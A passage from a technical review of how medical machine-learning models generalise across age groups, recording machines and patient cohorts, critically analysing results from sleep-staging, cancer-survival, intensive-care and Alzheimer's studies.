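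A linear model that includes age learns the slope of 0.1 and is exactly right at 80. But suppose the effect of age stops growing at 60. The true outcome at 80 is then X + 6, and the same model is too high by 2. A decision tree behaves differently again. It would separate the two training ages somewhere between them and treat anyone older like a 50-year-old, predicting X + 5. The errors at age 80 are:

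| What the age effect does | Age left out | Linear in age | Decision tree with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 4 too low | correct | 3 too low |
| Stops at 60 | 2 too low | 2 too high | 1 too low |
| Stops at 50 | 1 too low | 3 too high | correct |

The training data are identical in all three rows, so we cannot use them to choose between the models. The held-out result therefore depends partly on whether the shape built into the model happens to fit the data from the oldest patients.

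The sleep data split by age show that real trends can bend in this way. Going by Gagnon-Audet and colleagues' figures, people are awake in 16% of segments at ages 20 to 40, 29% at 40 to 60 and 28% at 60 to 80. The figure for the over-80s is 48%, whereas a straight line fitted to the three younger bands predicts 37%, and assuming no change after 60 to 80 predicts 28%.

Leaving age out violates invariance much as the yeast sample that lacked the target gene did, because the change between groups acts on the outcome itself. In the example, P(Y | S) differs between ages 30 and 50 whether S is X or the empty set, so the method of Peters and colleagues would find no invariant set. Including age restores the assumption only trivially, because invariance compares groups at values that occur in both, and no age occurs in two age bands.

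*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) describes the same problem for any hidden cause H. If the outcome is g(X) + H plus noise, its expected value given X is g(X) plus the average of H among people with that X. The inputs' own contribution, g(X), can be the same in every domain, but the best prediction changes whenever that average changes.

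They also created the problem deliberately by removing age from records of heart-failure patients. They predicted three-year survival using data from five medical studies, training on four and testing on the fifth, with each study held out in turn. ERM scored 93.2% on the training studies and 75.4% on the held-out ones. IRM scored 75.6% on the held-out studies, and their own method, which allows for hidden causes, scored 77.6%, with standard deviations of about one point. All these models lacked age, and the studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not show how much of ERM's 18-point fall came from the missing variable. It does suggest that IRM improved little on ERM once an important cause was missing.

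Reddy and colleagues show in a simulation that a hidden cause can reverse the apparent relationship between an input and the outcome. The outcome rose with the input X within every environment but fell with X in a regression on the pooled data. IRM, VREx and GroupDRO produced similar errors. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles, corrected the direction, and adding an input related to the hidden cause improved predictions further. They conclude that a model facing such shifts has to learn relationships specific to each environment as well as invariant ones, which bears on the dispute over causal features in tabular benchmarks.

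Many medical measurements are related to age, so removing the age column usually leaves some information about age in the data. Suppose that X in the worked example also rises by 0.1 per year and has a variance of 1 among people of the same age. An ordinary regression without age then gives X a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1, because the model uses X partly as a substitute for age. If the age effect keeps growing, the model's predictions at 80 are too low by 2 on average, instead of 4. This improvement depends on the relationship between X and age staying the same, and a new drug that lowers X in older patients without changing the outcome would alter it.

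Neither including age as a model input nor leaving it out is right in general. If the model's users will know each patient's age, it is reasonable to test both versions. If adding age makes the average error disappear, that suggests age has a direct effect that continues in the held-out group. If the error changes sign instead, that suggests the effect levels off.

### When the group label stands for something else

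Even a variable that meets the conditions can differ between groups together with several others. The five-machine sleep recordings in *WOODS*, known as CAP, are a clear case. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues use them to test whether a sleep-stage model works on an unfamiliar machine, but the machine with the much older sleepers, Machine C, stands out in other ways too:

| Machine | People | Average age | Share of segments awake | Accuracy with all machines in training | Accuracy when held out |
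|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 33 | 11% | 78.3% | 68.9% |
| B | 5 | 26 | 7% | 78.1% | 62.0% |
| C | 5 | 73 | 28% | 63.4% | 40.1% |
| D | 10 | 31 | 11% | 78.7% | 73.1% |
| E | 8 | 37 | 12% | 77.1% | 70.1% |

When Machine C is held out, the model scores 28 points lower on it than the average for the other four machines. When the model trains on all five, the gap is still 15 points. Unfamiliar equipment cannot easily explain this remaining half of the gap, because the model has already learned from Machine C's recordings. The small number of people is not enough to explain it either, since Machine B also has five people and the model reaches 78% on it.

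The other half appears only when Machine C is missing from training, and it could come from the machine, age or the different mix of sleep stages. Age could matter much more here than in the age-band data, where leaving out people aged 60 to 80 lowered performance by only about four points. Those models could still learn from the over-80s, while a CAP model that has never trained on Machine C has learned almost entirely from younger adults.

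Two other observations suggest that age does not fully explain the differences between machines. Machine B's people are the youngest, yet accuracy falls by 16 points when it is held out, more than for any machine except C. All five are men, and with so few people the drop may also reflect individual peculiarities. Machine C, meanwhile, has more deep sleep (the two deepest of the six stages) than age would predict. In the age-band data, deep sleep falls from 17% of sleeping time at ages 20 to 40 to 11% at 60 to 80 and 5% above 80. On Machine C it is 41%, compared with 27% to 33% on the other machines. If Machine C differed only in age, its share should be lower than theirs. Its patients may have had different sleep disorders, or the staff who marked the stages may have applied the rules differently.

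The 40% is therefore a fair measure of how badly a model trained on the other four machines does on this collection of recordings, but not of the effect of changing the machine. It is also weak evidence about whether invariance methods help with new equipment, even though IRM, GroupDRO and spectral decoupling all scored about 41% on Machine C.

### Separating the machine from the patients

The cleanest remedy is to vary machine and age separately, then together. A team could train a model on young adults recorded on Machine A, then test it on new groups of young adults on Machine C, older adults on Machine A, and older adults on Machine C. The first group changes only the machine and the second only the age, while the third shows whether changing both reduces performance more than their separate effects suggest. The CAP data contain little besides the third kind of group, in which machine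 and age both change.

Matching approximates this design with existing data. For each person on one machine, the researchers find someone of similar age, sex and diagnosis on the other, and compare accuracy within the pairs. Reweighting keeps everyone but gives more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in a machine's data. Suppose 80% of the people on the first machine are young, compared with 20% on the second. Accuracy on the first machine is 77% for the young and 67% for the old, or 75% overall. On the second it is 75% and 65%, or 67% overall. The raw difference is eight points. If the researchers give each young person on the second machine a weight of 4 and each old person a weight of 0.25, its age mix matches the first machine's and its overall accuracy becomes 73%. Age therefore accounts for six points of the raw difference, and the machine for the other two.

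Weighting also makes the average less precise. If the second machine had recorded only five people, one young and four old, the young person would supply four-fifths of the total weight, and the weighted average would be about as precise as one from 1.5 people. The problem is worse on Machine C, where the five people have a mean age of 73 and a standard deviation of six years, so there is probably nobody young to weight up. Machine E has the widest spread of ages among the others, but its eight people have a mean age of 37 and a standard deviation of 17 years, so few of them, if any, would be matches.

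Researchers can also reweight the training data so that the model learns mostly from people who resemble the target group. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) states that this is enough when the outcome is independent of the environment given the inputs. Only P(X) then differs between the groups, and each case's weight is the probability density of its inputs in the target group divided by their density in the training group. This condition is the invariance assumption with all the inputs as S. If age affects the outcome but is missing from the inputs, no weighting based on the remaining inputs is guaranteed to correct the model.

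Reweighting can run without problems and still improve predictions only slightly. *auton-survival* (2022), a software package for survival analysis, demonstrates reweighting on patients from two US regions. For models trained in Greater California and applied in Louisiana, reweighting improved the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.1312 to 0.1307 at five years. The recorded inputs may have differed little between the regions, or the important differences may have been in variables nobody recorded. Reweighting alone cannot show which explanation is right. If the groups are two sleep machines, recording the same people on both would be more informative than any choice of weights, because age, sex and diagnosis would then be identical by design.

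## Leaving out one group at a time

Researchers who hold out each group in turn can see whether accuracy drops for only one group or for all of them. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues did this for sleep staging with their four age bands, using 238,712 thirty-second segments.

### Sleep staging with each age band held out

The researchers filtered the four channels to keep frequencies between 0.3 and 30 hertz, standardised them, and passed them to a convolutional network designed for EEG. For ERM, the random search varied the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.001 and the number of segments per training step between 8 and 16. The researchers tried 20 settings, with three repeats of each, for every combination of nine methods and four held-out groups, so the full search required training 2,160 networks.

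For the reference accuracy, they trained ERM on all four bands and scored it on validation segments from each. The results for ERM were:

| Age band | People | Segments | Accuracy with all bands in training | Accuracy when held out | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 32 | 64,264 | 74.1% | 65.9% | 8.2 |
| 40–60 | 29 | 69,482 | 74.2% | 70.6% | 3.6 |
| 60–80 | 23 | 52,128 | 72.4% | 68.5% | 3.9 |
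| 80–100 | 16 | 52,838 | 69.2% | 64.2% | 5.0 |

The two end bands lose an average of 6.6 points and the two middle bands 3.8. One explanation is that the model has to extrapolate at the two ends. The losses also increase with distance to the nearest training band. The youngest band's average age is 26 years below the next band's, the over-80s' average is 21 years above the previous band's, and each middle band's average is 16 years from its nearest neighbour's.

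Training set size does not explain the pattern. Leaving out the over-80s removes the fewest people but produces the second-largest gap, and leaving out ages 40 to 60 removes the most segments but produces the smallest gap. However, even if the gaps were in random order, the two largest would fall at the two ends of the age range one time in six.

The youngest band's score is also unstable, with a standard error of 2.1 points over the three searches, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the other bands. With oracle selection, the difference between end and middle bands shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.2, so more than half of the end bands' extra loss comes from a poor choice of settings, mostly for the youngest band. A real user would see that loss too, but better validation might prevent it without any data from younger people.

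Napoli and Borin found that model selection also limited performance with phone data. For models that combined several modifications, selection by validation on the training domains achieved 53% of the improvement from oracle selection when they held out a dataset, and 26% when they held out a position on the body.

### Two reasons for low accuracy over 80

The over-80s have the lowest held-out accuracy, 64.2%. When the training data include all bands, the over-80s score 69.2% and the three younger bands average 73.6%. Leaving the over-80s out of training therefore accounts for five points of the gap of about nine between 64.2% and 73.6%. Adding older people to the training data might recover those five points, but the remaining gap of roughly four points would persist.

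This calculation makes several approximations:

- It treats the four points as the difficulty of the age group. But the over-80s supply only 16 of the 100 people, and a model trained on as many old sleepers as young ones might do better on them.
- It takes the younger bands' accuracy from a model that also learned from the over-80s. A hospital extending a model to older patients would start from the accuracy of a model trained on the under-80s alone, which Gagnon-Audet and colleagues do not report.
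- Adding the over-80s gives the reference model 28% more segments to learn from, which may account for some of the five points.
- The validation segments that supply the reference scores also served to choose the settings, which tends to raise those scores a little.

It is also unclear whether the reference scores were measured on people who were not in the training data. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues do not state that they kept each person's segments together when they set aside validation data. A worked example in their software documentation splits each domain's samples by a fixed fraction, without tracking which person each sample came from. That example uses images of handwritten digits, so they may have split the sleep data differently. If they did use the same routine, segments from one person's night were probably in both the training and validation sets.

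The reference scores would then be too high. Saeb and colleagues found a difference of about five points between familiar and new people in activity data, which would be enough to explain the over-80s' entire gap. Familiarity probably adds less here, at most 3.8 points, which is the average gap in the middle bands. If it adds the same amount for the over-80s, at least 1.3 points of their gap must have another cause, such as age. This problem affects the four-point part less, since familiarity would raise the reference scores of all four bands.

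The *Sleep stage classification* test in Meta's NeuralBench software splits the same collection of recordings by person. Checking the age-band reference scores with this kind of split would take one more search of 60 networks.

### How the mix of sleep stages changes

The label shift between the age bands is easier to interpret in hours. Dividing the segment counts by two nights per person gives these approximate figures:

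| Age band | Hours asleep per night | Hours awake per night | Share of segments awake | Share in the deepest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 16% | 6.6% |
| 40–60 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 29% | 2.0% |
| 60–80 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 28% | 2.7% |
| 80–100 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 48% | 0.4% |

All four age bands contain about seven hours of sleep per night. The over-80s have a much larger share of waking because their recordings include 6.6 hours of it. Older people lie awake more at night, but that alone is unlikely to account for all 6.6 hours. The home recordings lasted about 20 hours each, according to PhysioNet's *Sleep-EDF Database Expanded* (2013), the source of the data. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues removed only the unlabelled stretches at the start and end, so some of the label shift probably reflects how much of the day remained in each recording.

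Other researchers trim the same data more closely. Moris and Larrabide (2023), in *Evaluating sleep-stage classification*, kept 20 minutes of waking before and after sleep, and Meta keeps at most 30 minutes.

Trimming can change the accuracy. Suppose a model recognised 90% of waking segments, 40% of the lightest sleep stage and 75% of every other stage, whatever the sleeper's age. It would be 75% accurate on the youngest band and 78% on the over-80s, who have more waking segments. If waking is the easiest stage, the four-point deficit understates how much harder the over-80s' sleep is to classify. Recall for each stage would help to settle this, but the published results for the age bands give only overall accuracy.

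Deep sleep matters most when the youngest band is held out. These 32 people supply 59% of all deep-sleep segments. Without them, 3,009 remain, or 1.7% of the other bands' segments, and the model is then tested on a group in which the share is 6.6%. The training procedure gives rare stages more weight, but this cannot replace the missing variety. A model that misclassified every deep-sleep segment would lose 6.6 points of accuracy on the youngest band and only 0.4 on the over-80s, so the over-80s' score barely reflects how well the model recognises deep sleep.

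Moris and Larrabide avoided part of this problem by merging the two deepest stages. They trained a separate classifier on each of four age groups, the oldest with 16 people aged 85 to 101, and tested the classifiers on new people. Age improved the classification of some stages and worsened that of others, which an overall score would hide. But their method was weak, and an early version using all channels reached an average F-score (which combines precision and recall) of only 46%.

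*SLEEPYLAND* (2025) estimates how the F-score for each sleep stage varies with age in four models, separately for men and women and with measures of breathing interruptions and leg movements set to zero. This helps separate the effects of age from those of two sleep problems that often come with it, and could show why the over-80s are harder to classify even when the training data include them.

### Two studies in one dataset

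The two recording machines in the age-band data belong to different studies. Between 1987 and 1991, researchers recorded healthy people aged 25 to 101 at home, using a modified portable cassette player. In 1994, 22 people with mild difficulty falling asleep wore a small radio transmitter for two nights in hospital, one on the sleeping drug temazepam and one on a placebo.

*Multiscale neural dynamics in sleep transition volatility across age scales* (Sirpal, Sikora and Refai, 2024) lists the ages of the hospital participants. Twelve were under 40 and the oldest was 79, so all 16 over-80s must have slept at home with the cassette recorder. Because 62 of the 84 younger people did too, unfamiliar equipment cannot explain the over-80s' four-point deficit. Poorer signals from the cassettes might contribute to it, but probably not by much, since at least 19 of the 23 people aged 60 to 80 used the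 same recorder and that age group reaches 72.4%.

For the youngest band, differences in equipment, rather than age, could plausibly explain the result. Holding this band out leaves only 10 hospital participants in the training data, while 12 of the 32 test participants come from the hospital study. Half of the nights from those 12 participants followed a dose of temazepam.

The studies differ especially in one channel. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues describe it as an electrocardiogram, but PhysioNet lists muscle activity at the chin and no electrocardiogram. The hospital equipment sampled this signal 100 times a second, while the home recordings contain a smoothed version with one value per second. The smoothed version can't represent frequencies above 0.5 hertz, and the filter removes those below 0.3 hertz, so little of the signal should remain for the home sleepers. A model could learn from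 the hospital recordings to use muscle activity, which would be almost absent from the home recordings.

Repeating the test on just the 78 people who slept at home would remove the difference in equipment, but would leave only 20 people in the youngest band.

### Which training methods helped

With settings chosen on the training bands, the held-out accuracy of six methods was:

| Method | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | Average |
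|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | 69.9% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% |
| IB-ERM | 69.4% | 72.6% | 69.8% | 66.2% | 69.5% |
| ERM | 65.9% | 70.6% | 68.5% | 64.2% | 67.3% |
| GroupDRO | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.1% | 60.5% | 65.2% |
| IRM | 60.8% | 67.7% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 62.7% |
| VREx | 57.2% | 58.8% | 56.8% | 51.7% | 56.1% |

Three more methods scored below ERM on average. Every method in the table does worst on the over-80s, and ranking the methods by their scores on this age band gives the same order as ranking them by their averages.

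The gains from spectral decoupling and IB-ERM may have little to do with age. Both methods constrain the network in a general way, while IRM, VREx and GroupDRO, which compare age bands, all did worse than ERM. A method that works better on new people of any age would raise the accuracy on a held-out band and could raise the reference accuracy just as much. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues give reference scores for ERM only, so we cannot tell whether spectral decoupling narrowed the gap between the two accuracies or raised both equally.

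Spectral decoupling's advantage did not carry over to other data either. It averaged 66.2% across the benchmark's five real datasets with held-out domains, while ERM averaged 66.4%. IB-ERM averaged 67.6%, but much of its lead came from one dataset of sign-language videos.

When the over-80s are the held-out group, VREx scores 12 points below ERM, its largest gap, and less than four points above a rule that always answers "awake". This result is puzzling. A model can lower the VREx penalty by getting worse on the easier age bands, but the three remaining bands are about equally easy.

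The search range does not obviously explain the result. The penalty weight was sampled from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so about three in 20 draws should have been below 1, where the penalty is probably small enough for VREx to behave much like ERM. The cause may be the implementation or the training schedule, so the score is weak evidence against the idea behind the method.

### Emotions in younger and older people

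Poyiadzi and colleagues varied which age groups they included in the training data for facial expression recognition, and how many. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues, 2026) summarises their experiment. Excluding age groups from training affected performance on unseen groups, particularly neighbouring ones. Training on more age groups tended to improve it.

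The effect on neighbours fits the sleep results, where the gap grew with the distance to the nearest training band. The benefit of more groups is harder to interpret, because adding a group usually adds people too. For a fairer test, researchers could use the sleep data to train one model on the 23 people aged 60 to 80 and another on 23 people from all three younger bands, then test both on the over-80s. If closeness in age matters more than variety, the model trained on ages 60 to 80 should do better.

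Poyiadzi and colleagues used posed expressions, whereas Fournier and colleagues studied people during computer exercises for memory, attention and other mental skills. They used an existing collection of recordings of older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, and repeated the procedure with 52 young adults with an average age of 21. Both groups talked to an on-screen assistant that a person operated out of sight.

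Annotators described short clips of the young adults in the same two ways as in the older collection. They used 23 emotion labels, such as "frustrated" and "proud", and five scales, mostly from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people judge events. For example, one scale runs from predictable to unexpected, and another rates how well the person can cope.

The researchers then trained models on one age group and tested them on the other. Models that predicted emotion labels fell to chance, while those that predicted the scales stayed above it, though a system meant to guide therapy would need to do much better than that. Training on both age groups did not improve results over training only on the group being tested.

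Both kinds of model had to generalise between the same young and old groups, so the fall to chance depends on what the model has to predict as well as on the people. Part of the difference between the groups may also come from cognitive impairment, which only the dataset of older people was designed to include.

### Higher accuracy on held-out cohorts

Accuracy can also be higher on a held-out group than in an ordinary test. In *CNN-GRU-KAN*, Fu, Jiang and Al-qaness (2026) used the forces under people's feet to detect Parkinson's disease. Their data cover 93 patients and 73 healthy people in three cohorts, each with a different walking task. They cut the signals into windows of about one second and kept each person's windows on the same side of every split.

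| Cohort | People | Accuracy when trained on the same cohort | Accuracy when trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking over ground | 47 | 94.7% | 97.9% |
| Walking with a mental task | 55 | 95.6% | 98.1% |
| Walking on a treadmill | 64 | 97.9% | 98.3% |

The gaps are negative, probably because the same-cohort models were trained on far fewer people. For walking over ground, tenfold cross-validation within one cohort leaves about 42 people for training, while the other two cohorts supply 119. Cross-validation on all three cohorts pooled, with about 149 people in training, is a fairer reference. It reached 98.4%, and the held-out scores are 0.1 to 0.5 points lower.

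These differences amount to very few people. If everyone supplied the same number of windows, the errors would equal about one misclassified person in each held-out cohort and between one and three in the same-cohort tests.

Fu and colleagues conclude that their network detects signs of Parkinson's disease that hold in every cohort. This may be true, but they report held-out results only for their own network, and a simpler one might have done equally well. The shift between cohorts may also be mild, since all three have the same 18 force signals and the share of people with Parkinson's varies only from 53% to 62%, much less than the share of waking varies in the sleep data.

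## Training on one cohort and testing on another

Holding out one group at a time usually leaves most of the dataset for training. Many hospitals face a harder problem because they have records of one kind of patient and want predictions for another. Researchers simulate this by training a model on one cohort, or on one side of a cutoff, and testing it on the other.

### Survival in cancer patients

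Pfisterer, Harbron and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies*, predicted how long patients with lymphoma or lung cancer would survive. Their models had only about five inputs, such as age, laboratory results and a doctor's rating of how well the patient manages daily life. They tested five changes of cohort:

| Split | Trained on | Tested on | Training patients | Source domains | Test patients |
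|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Lymphoma patients in a randomised trial | Lymphoma patients in ordinary care | 1,060 | 1 | 733 |
| Subtype | Six lung-cancer trials | A trial in squamous lung cancer | 3,111 | 6 | 107 |
| Treatment | Some treatment groups in lung-cancer trials | Other treatment groups | 2,857 | 8 | 254 |
| Age | Lymphoma patients up to 60 | Lymphoma patients over 60 | 542 | 4 | 191 |
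| Risk | Lymphoma patients at low or intermediate risk | Lymphoma patients at high risk | 582 | 4 | 151 |

The age and risk splits each add up to 733 patients, the size of the ordinary-care cohort, so they probably divide the same people in two ways. For the subtype split, the appendix lists the squamous trial as the target, but the main text describes it as the source.

The researchers measured three kinds of shift between the training and test cohorts:

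- For covariate shift, they used logistic regression to estimate each patient's probability of belonging to the test cohort, given the inputs. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two cohorts' distributions of this probability, which is how far one distribution would have to move, on average, to match the other. They counted a distance above 0.1 as a shift.
- For label shift, they used the log-rank test, which compares the deaths over time in each cohort with the number expected if survival were the same in both. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as a shift.
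- For concept shift, they fitted one survival model to the training cohort and another to part of the test cohort, and compared how well the two fitted the test cohort. Their measure of fit was the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and they counted a difference above 6 as a shift.

They scored each model by its concordance index, the probability that it assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first. Random guessing would score 0.5.

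| Split | Covariate shift (distance) | Label shift (log-rank statistic) | Concept shift (AIC difference) | ERM | Best domain-generalisation method | Model trained on the test cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 0.25 | 23.49 | 12.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Subtype | 0.02 | 12.43 | 19.24 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Treatment | 0.01 | 3.89 | 6.32 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Age | 0.01 | 5.55 | 2.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
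| Risk | 0.03 | 8.75 | 16.33 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Pfisterer and colleagues mark no shift for the age split in their overview, but by their own threshold they should have marked label shift. The age split's log-rank statistic of 5.55 has a p-value of 0.02, and they marked the treatment split, whose statistic is only 3.89.

The distance of 0.01 is also odd. They took the lymphoma inputs from a standard prognostic index, and age over 60 is one of its five risk factors. If age was an input, a logistic regression could separate the two cohorts almost perfectly and the distance would be close to 1. They may have removed age for this split, in which case the models had to predict survival in older patients without age as an input. The same doubt applies to the risk split, because doctors usually calculate lymphoma risk from those five factors.

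The results show no visible loss that a better method could recover. ERM trained on younger patients had a concordance index of 0.71 on older ones. The model trained on older patients, which the paper calls the oracle, scored 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over ten repeats. The oracle probably scored lower because it had at most 191 people to learn from. The concordance index ignores calibration, so the model trained on younger patients may still predict too many survivors among older ones.

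The subtype split looks more like a real failure, since ERM scored 0.59 and the model trained on the test cohort scored 0.65. The risk split had nearly as large an AIC difference, yet ERM did best there. Pfisterer and colleagues warn that these differences are comparable only when the test cohort stays the same, so they kept the squamous trial as the test cohort and removed training trials two at a time. As the AIC difference rose from 16.6 to 20.5, ERM fell from 0.63 to 0.56 and the best domain-generalisation method fell from 0.63 to 0.59. Removing trials also left less training data, which may explain part of both declines.

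The column for domain-generalisation methods shows the best of seven methods as judged on the test cohort, which favours these methods. For the age split, the best method fits a model to each source domain and keeps the part common to all of them. When the researchers instead chose the method by validation on the training cohorts, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.66 for the age split and from 0.63 to 0.60 for the subtype split. Domain-generalisation methods kept a clear advantage over ERM only on the treatment split.

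Their results for IRM are hard to interpret. It scored below 0.5 on three of the five splits, and a variant that infers its own domains scored 0.29 on the risk split. Reversing that variant's ranking would have given 0.71, higher than any other method's score. They point out that overfitting can push a score below chance, but a fault in the implementation seems at least as likely.

### A single cut at 75 in intensive care

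*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design with far more patients. It combines two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. The 135,810 patients aged 75 or under supplied the training, validation and in-distribution test data, and the 51,617 patients aged 76 and over were the held-out group. The model takes up to 14 days of measurements in two-hour steps and predicts whether each of six events will occur in the next 24 hours: acute kidney injury, acute respiratory distress syndrome, circulatory failure, death, delirium or sepsis.

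Their method, cDEEP, tries to find the direct causes of each event and ignore the other inputs. It trains a network with a penalty on every input used, and keeps between 17 and 27 of the 39 inputs, depending on the event. On new patients aged 75 or under, the AUC was 0.915 for kidney injury, 0.906 for death and 0.688 for respiratory distress. Cheng and colleagues plot the results for the older patients and describe the accuracy as high. They do not give the size of the gap between the two age groups in the article itself.

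In most comparisons on the older patients, cDEEP with only the selected inputs matched or beat IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and dropout, a common technique against overfitting. A version fine-tuned on all 39 inputs did better. In theory, using only the true causes gives the lowest worst-case error when anything except the mechanism that produces the outcome can change. The change from younger to older patients was evidently not that worst case, because the extra inputs still carried useful information.

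The selected inputs also probably include some that are not causes. For kidney injury, they include creatinine, which doctors use to diagnose the condition and which rises because the kidneys are failing. The experiment therefore compares a short list of inputs with a long one more than it compares causes with everything else.

With a single cut at 75, one pooled score for the older patients, whose median age is 83, cannot show whether performance falls steadily from 76 or mainly among the very old. There is also no test from older to younger patients, and a cut at 65 might rank the methods differently. Outcome rates differ across the cut too. Kidney injury occurs in 35% of admissions up to age 75 and 43% of admissions above it, and death occurs in 4.8% and 8.2% respectively. The position of the cut can matter even more in small datasets. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) includes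 a stroke dataset cut at 32, so the model trains on young people, who rarely have strokes.

Some researchers vary the strength of the shift instead. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) trains a model of 14-day mortality on patients aged 18 to 52, then tests it on mixtures with a rising share of patients over 85. This helps check whether an alarm goes off in time, but it shows little more about the effect of age, because accuracy on each mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two groups.

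*Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) samples chest X-rays so that younger patients are more likely to be used for training and older patients for testing. The youngest patients are about 55 times as likely as the oldest to enter the training set at the medium setting, and about 3,000 times as likely at the strongest. This avoids an arbitrary age threshold, but a few older patients can remain in training, so the test is closer to subpopulation shift than to domain generalisation.

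In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), models trained mostly on younger patients made large errors when estimating the age of older ones, and models trained mostly on older patients did the same with younger ones. Part of this error is unavoidable when the model is predicting age itself, so the result is weak evidence about diagnosing lesions.

### Every age band against every other

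Wang, Erus and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, trained models on each group in turn and tested them on all the others. They pooled brain scans and other data from 15,363 people in 20 studies, and grouped them by age, sex, race and study. Individual comparisons are much smaller, since the task of telling Alzheimer's disease from good health has 2,095 people and the schizophrenia task has 1,019. Most of the rest are 11,601 healthy people whose age the models estimate from a scan.

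For Alzheimer's disease, the inputs include the volumes of 145 brain regions, age, clinical and genetic data and, for about half the people, a short test of memory and thinking. Doctors use similar tests when they diagnose the disease, which probably makes the task easier in every group.

Neural networks tested on people up to 65 had an AUC of 0.935 when trained on that age group and 0.825 when trained on people over 80. A shortage of training data cannot explain the difference of 0.11, because the over-80 group supplied 409 people for training and the younger group only about 250.

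The type of model explains a good deal of it. The researchers also built ensembles, which combine neural networks with decision trees and other methods. For the same comparison, the ensembles scored 0.963 and 0.924, so the loss shrank to four points. The full results for ensembles are in an earlier version of the paper, *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations* (2023). In this table, the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows models tested on new people from their own age band:

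| Trained on (people in band) | Tested on up to 65 | 65–70 | 70–75 | 75–80 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 65 (312) | 0.963 | 0.923 | 0.932 | 0.886 | 0.851 |
| 65–70 (421) | 0.940 | 0.924 | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
| 70–75 (491) | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| 75–80 (461) | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| Over 80 (409) | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.908 |

Compared with training on the test band itself, training on a different band was worse in all eight comparisons involving the youngest band, by an average of 3.4 points. In the other twelve comparisons, it was better by an average of 1.2 points. Splitting the data only at 65 would therefore have made age appear to matter a lot, while splitting it only at 75 might have made age appear to hardly matter.

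Alzheimer's disease that begins before 65 often affects the brain in a different pattern, which may be why the youngest band stands out. The mix of studies also differs between bands, with one early American study, ADNI-1, supplying 22% of the over-80s but only 8% of the youngest band. Some of the apparent effect of age could therefore come from differences in scanners or recruitment.

Changing the study mattered more than changing the age band. The average loss was 4.5 points across the twelve comparisons between studies and 0.7 points across the twenty between age bands. A model tested on a new age band has usually been trained on scans from the same studies. Sex made even less difference, at most 0.6 points in either direction.

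With neural networks, Wang and colleagues found a significant loss for all but five target groups. The exceptions were Asian participants in the Alzheimer's task and, in the schizophrenia task, women, people aged 30 to 35, Native Americans and Asian participants. Four of these groups had at most 162 people. The fifth, women with or without schizophrenia, had 381, but a network trained on them alone reached an AUC of only 0.620. Networks trained on these groups alone are easy to match, so the lack of a significant loss is poor evidence that the groups resemble the others.

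### How far apart the groups are

To measure the difference between groups, Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict each person's sex, age band, race and study. They then compared the network's internal features using the maximum mean discrepancy. For groups A and B, its estimate is:

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The distance between two groups is zero on average if they have the same distribution. It was 0.17 between men and women, 0.26 between two phases of the ADNI study, and 0.42 between people up to 65 and people over 80. It rose gradually with the difference in age.

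The distance is largest between the youngest and oldest bands, which fits the poor results between them, but it does not reliably predict how much performance drops. Models trained on ages 65 to 70 did better on the over-80s than models trained on the over-80s. The distance is also the same in both directions, but performance dropped by 5.7 points when models trained on the youngest band were tested on the oldest, and by 3.9 points in the reverse direction.

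One likely reason is that the measure describes only covariate shift, so it can miss a change in how brain volume relates to diagnosis. Another is that the network learns whatever features best distinguish the age bands, including ones unrelated to the disease. If age is an input, the distance will grow with age even if every other input stays the same.

### Adding a tenth of the target group

Wang and colleagues next allowed the models to learn from 10% of the target group, with diagnoses. They minimised a weighted sum of two average losses, with the weight α between 0 and 1:

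(1 − α) × average loss on the source group + α × average loss on the target group

Suppose the source is the 409 people over 80 and the target sample is 31 people up to 65. Pooling everyone with equal weight gives the target group a share α = 0.07 of the total weight. At α = 0.5, each target person counts 13 times as much as each source person. This brings the model closer to the target group but makes it more sensitive to chance. In the error bound that Wang and colleagues use, the term for chance error depends on α²/n + (1 − α)²/m, where n is the number of target people and m the number of source people. By this formula, the weighted sample is only as informative as 115 equally weighted people, compared with 440 under simple pooling. A high α is worth using only if the groups differ enough to justify this loss.

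They chose α by cross-validation from values between 0.5 and 0.91. This range excluded the much smaller values that their own theory recommends when target data are scarce and the groups are similar, so the search cannot show how much the weighting added to the benefit of simply including the 31 people.

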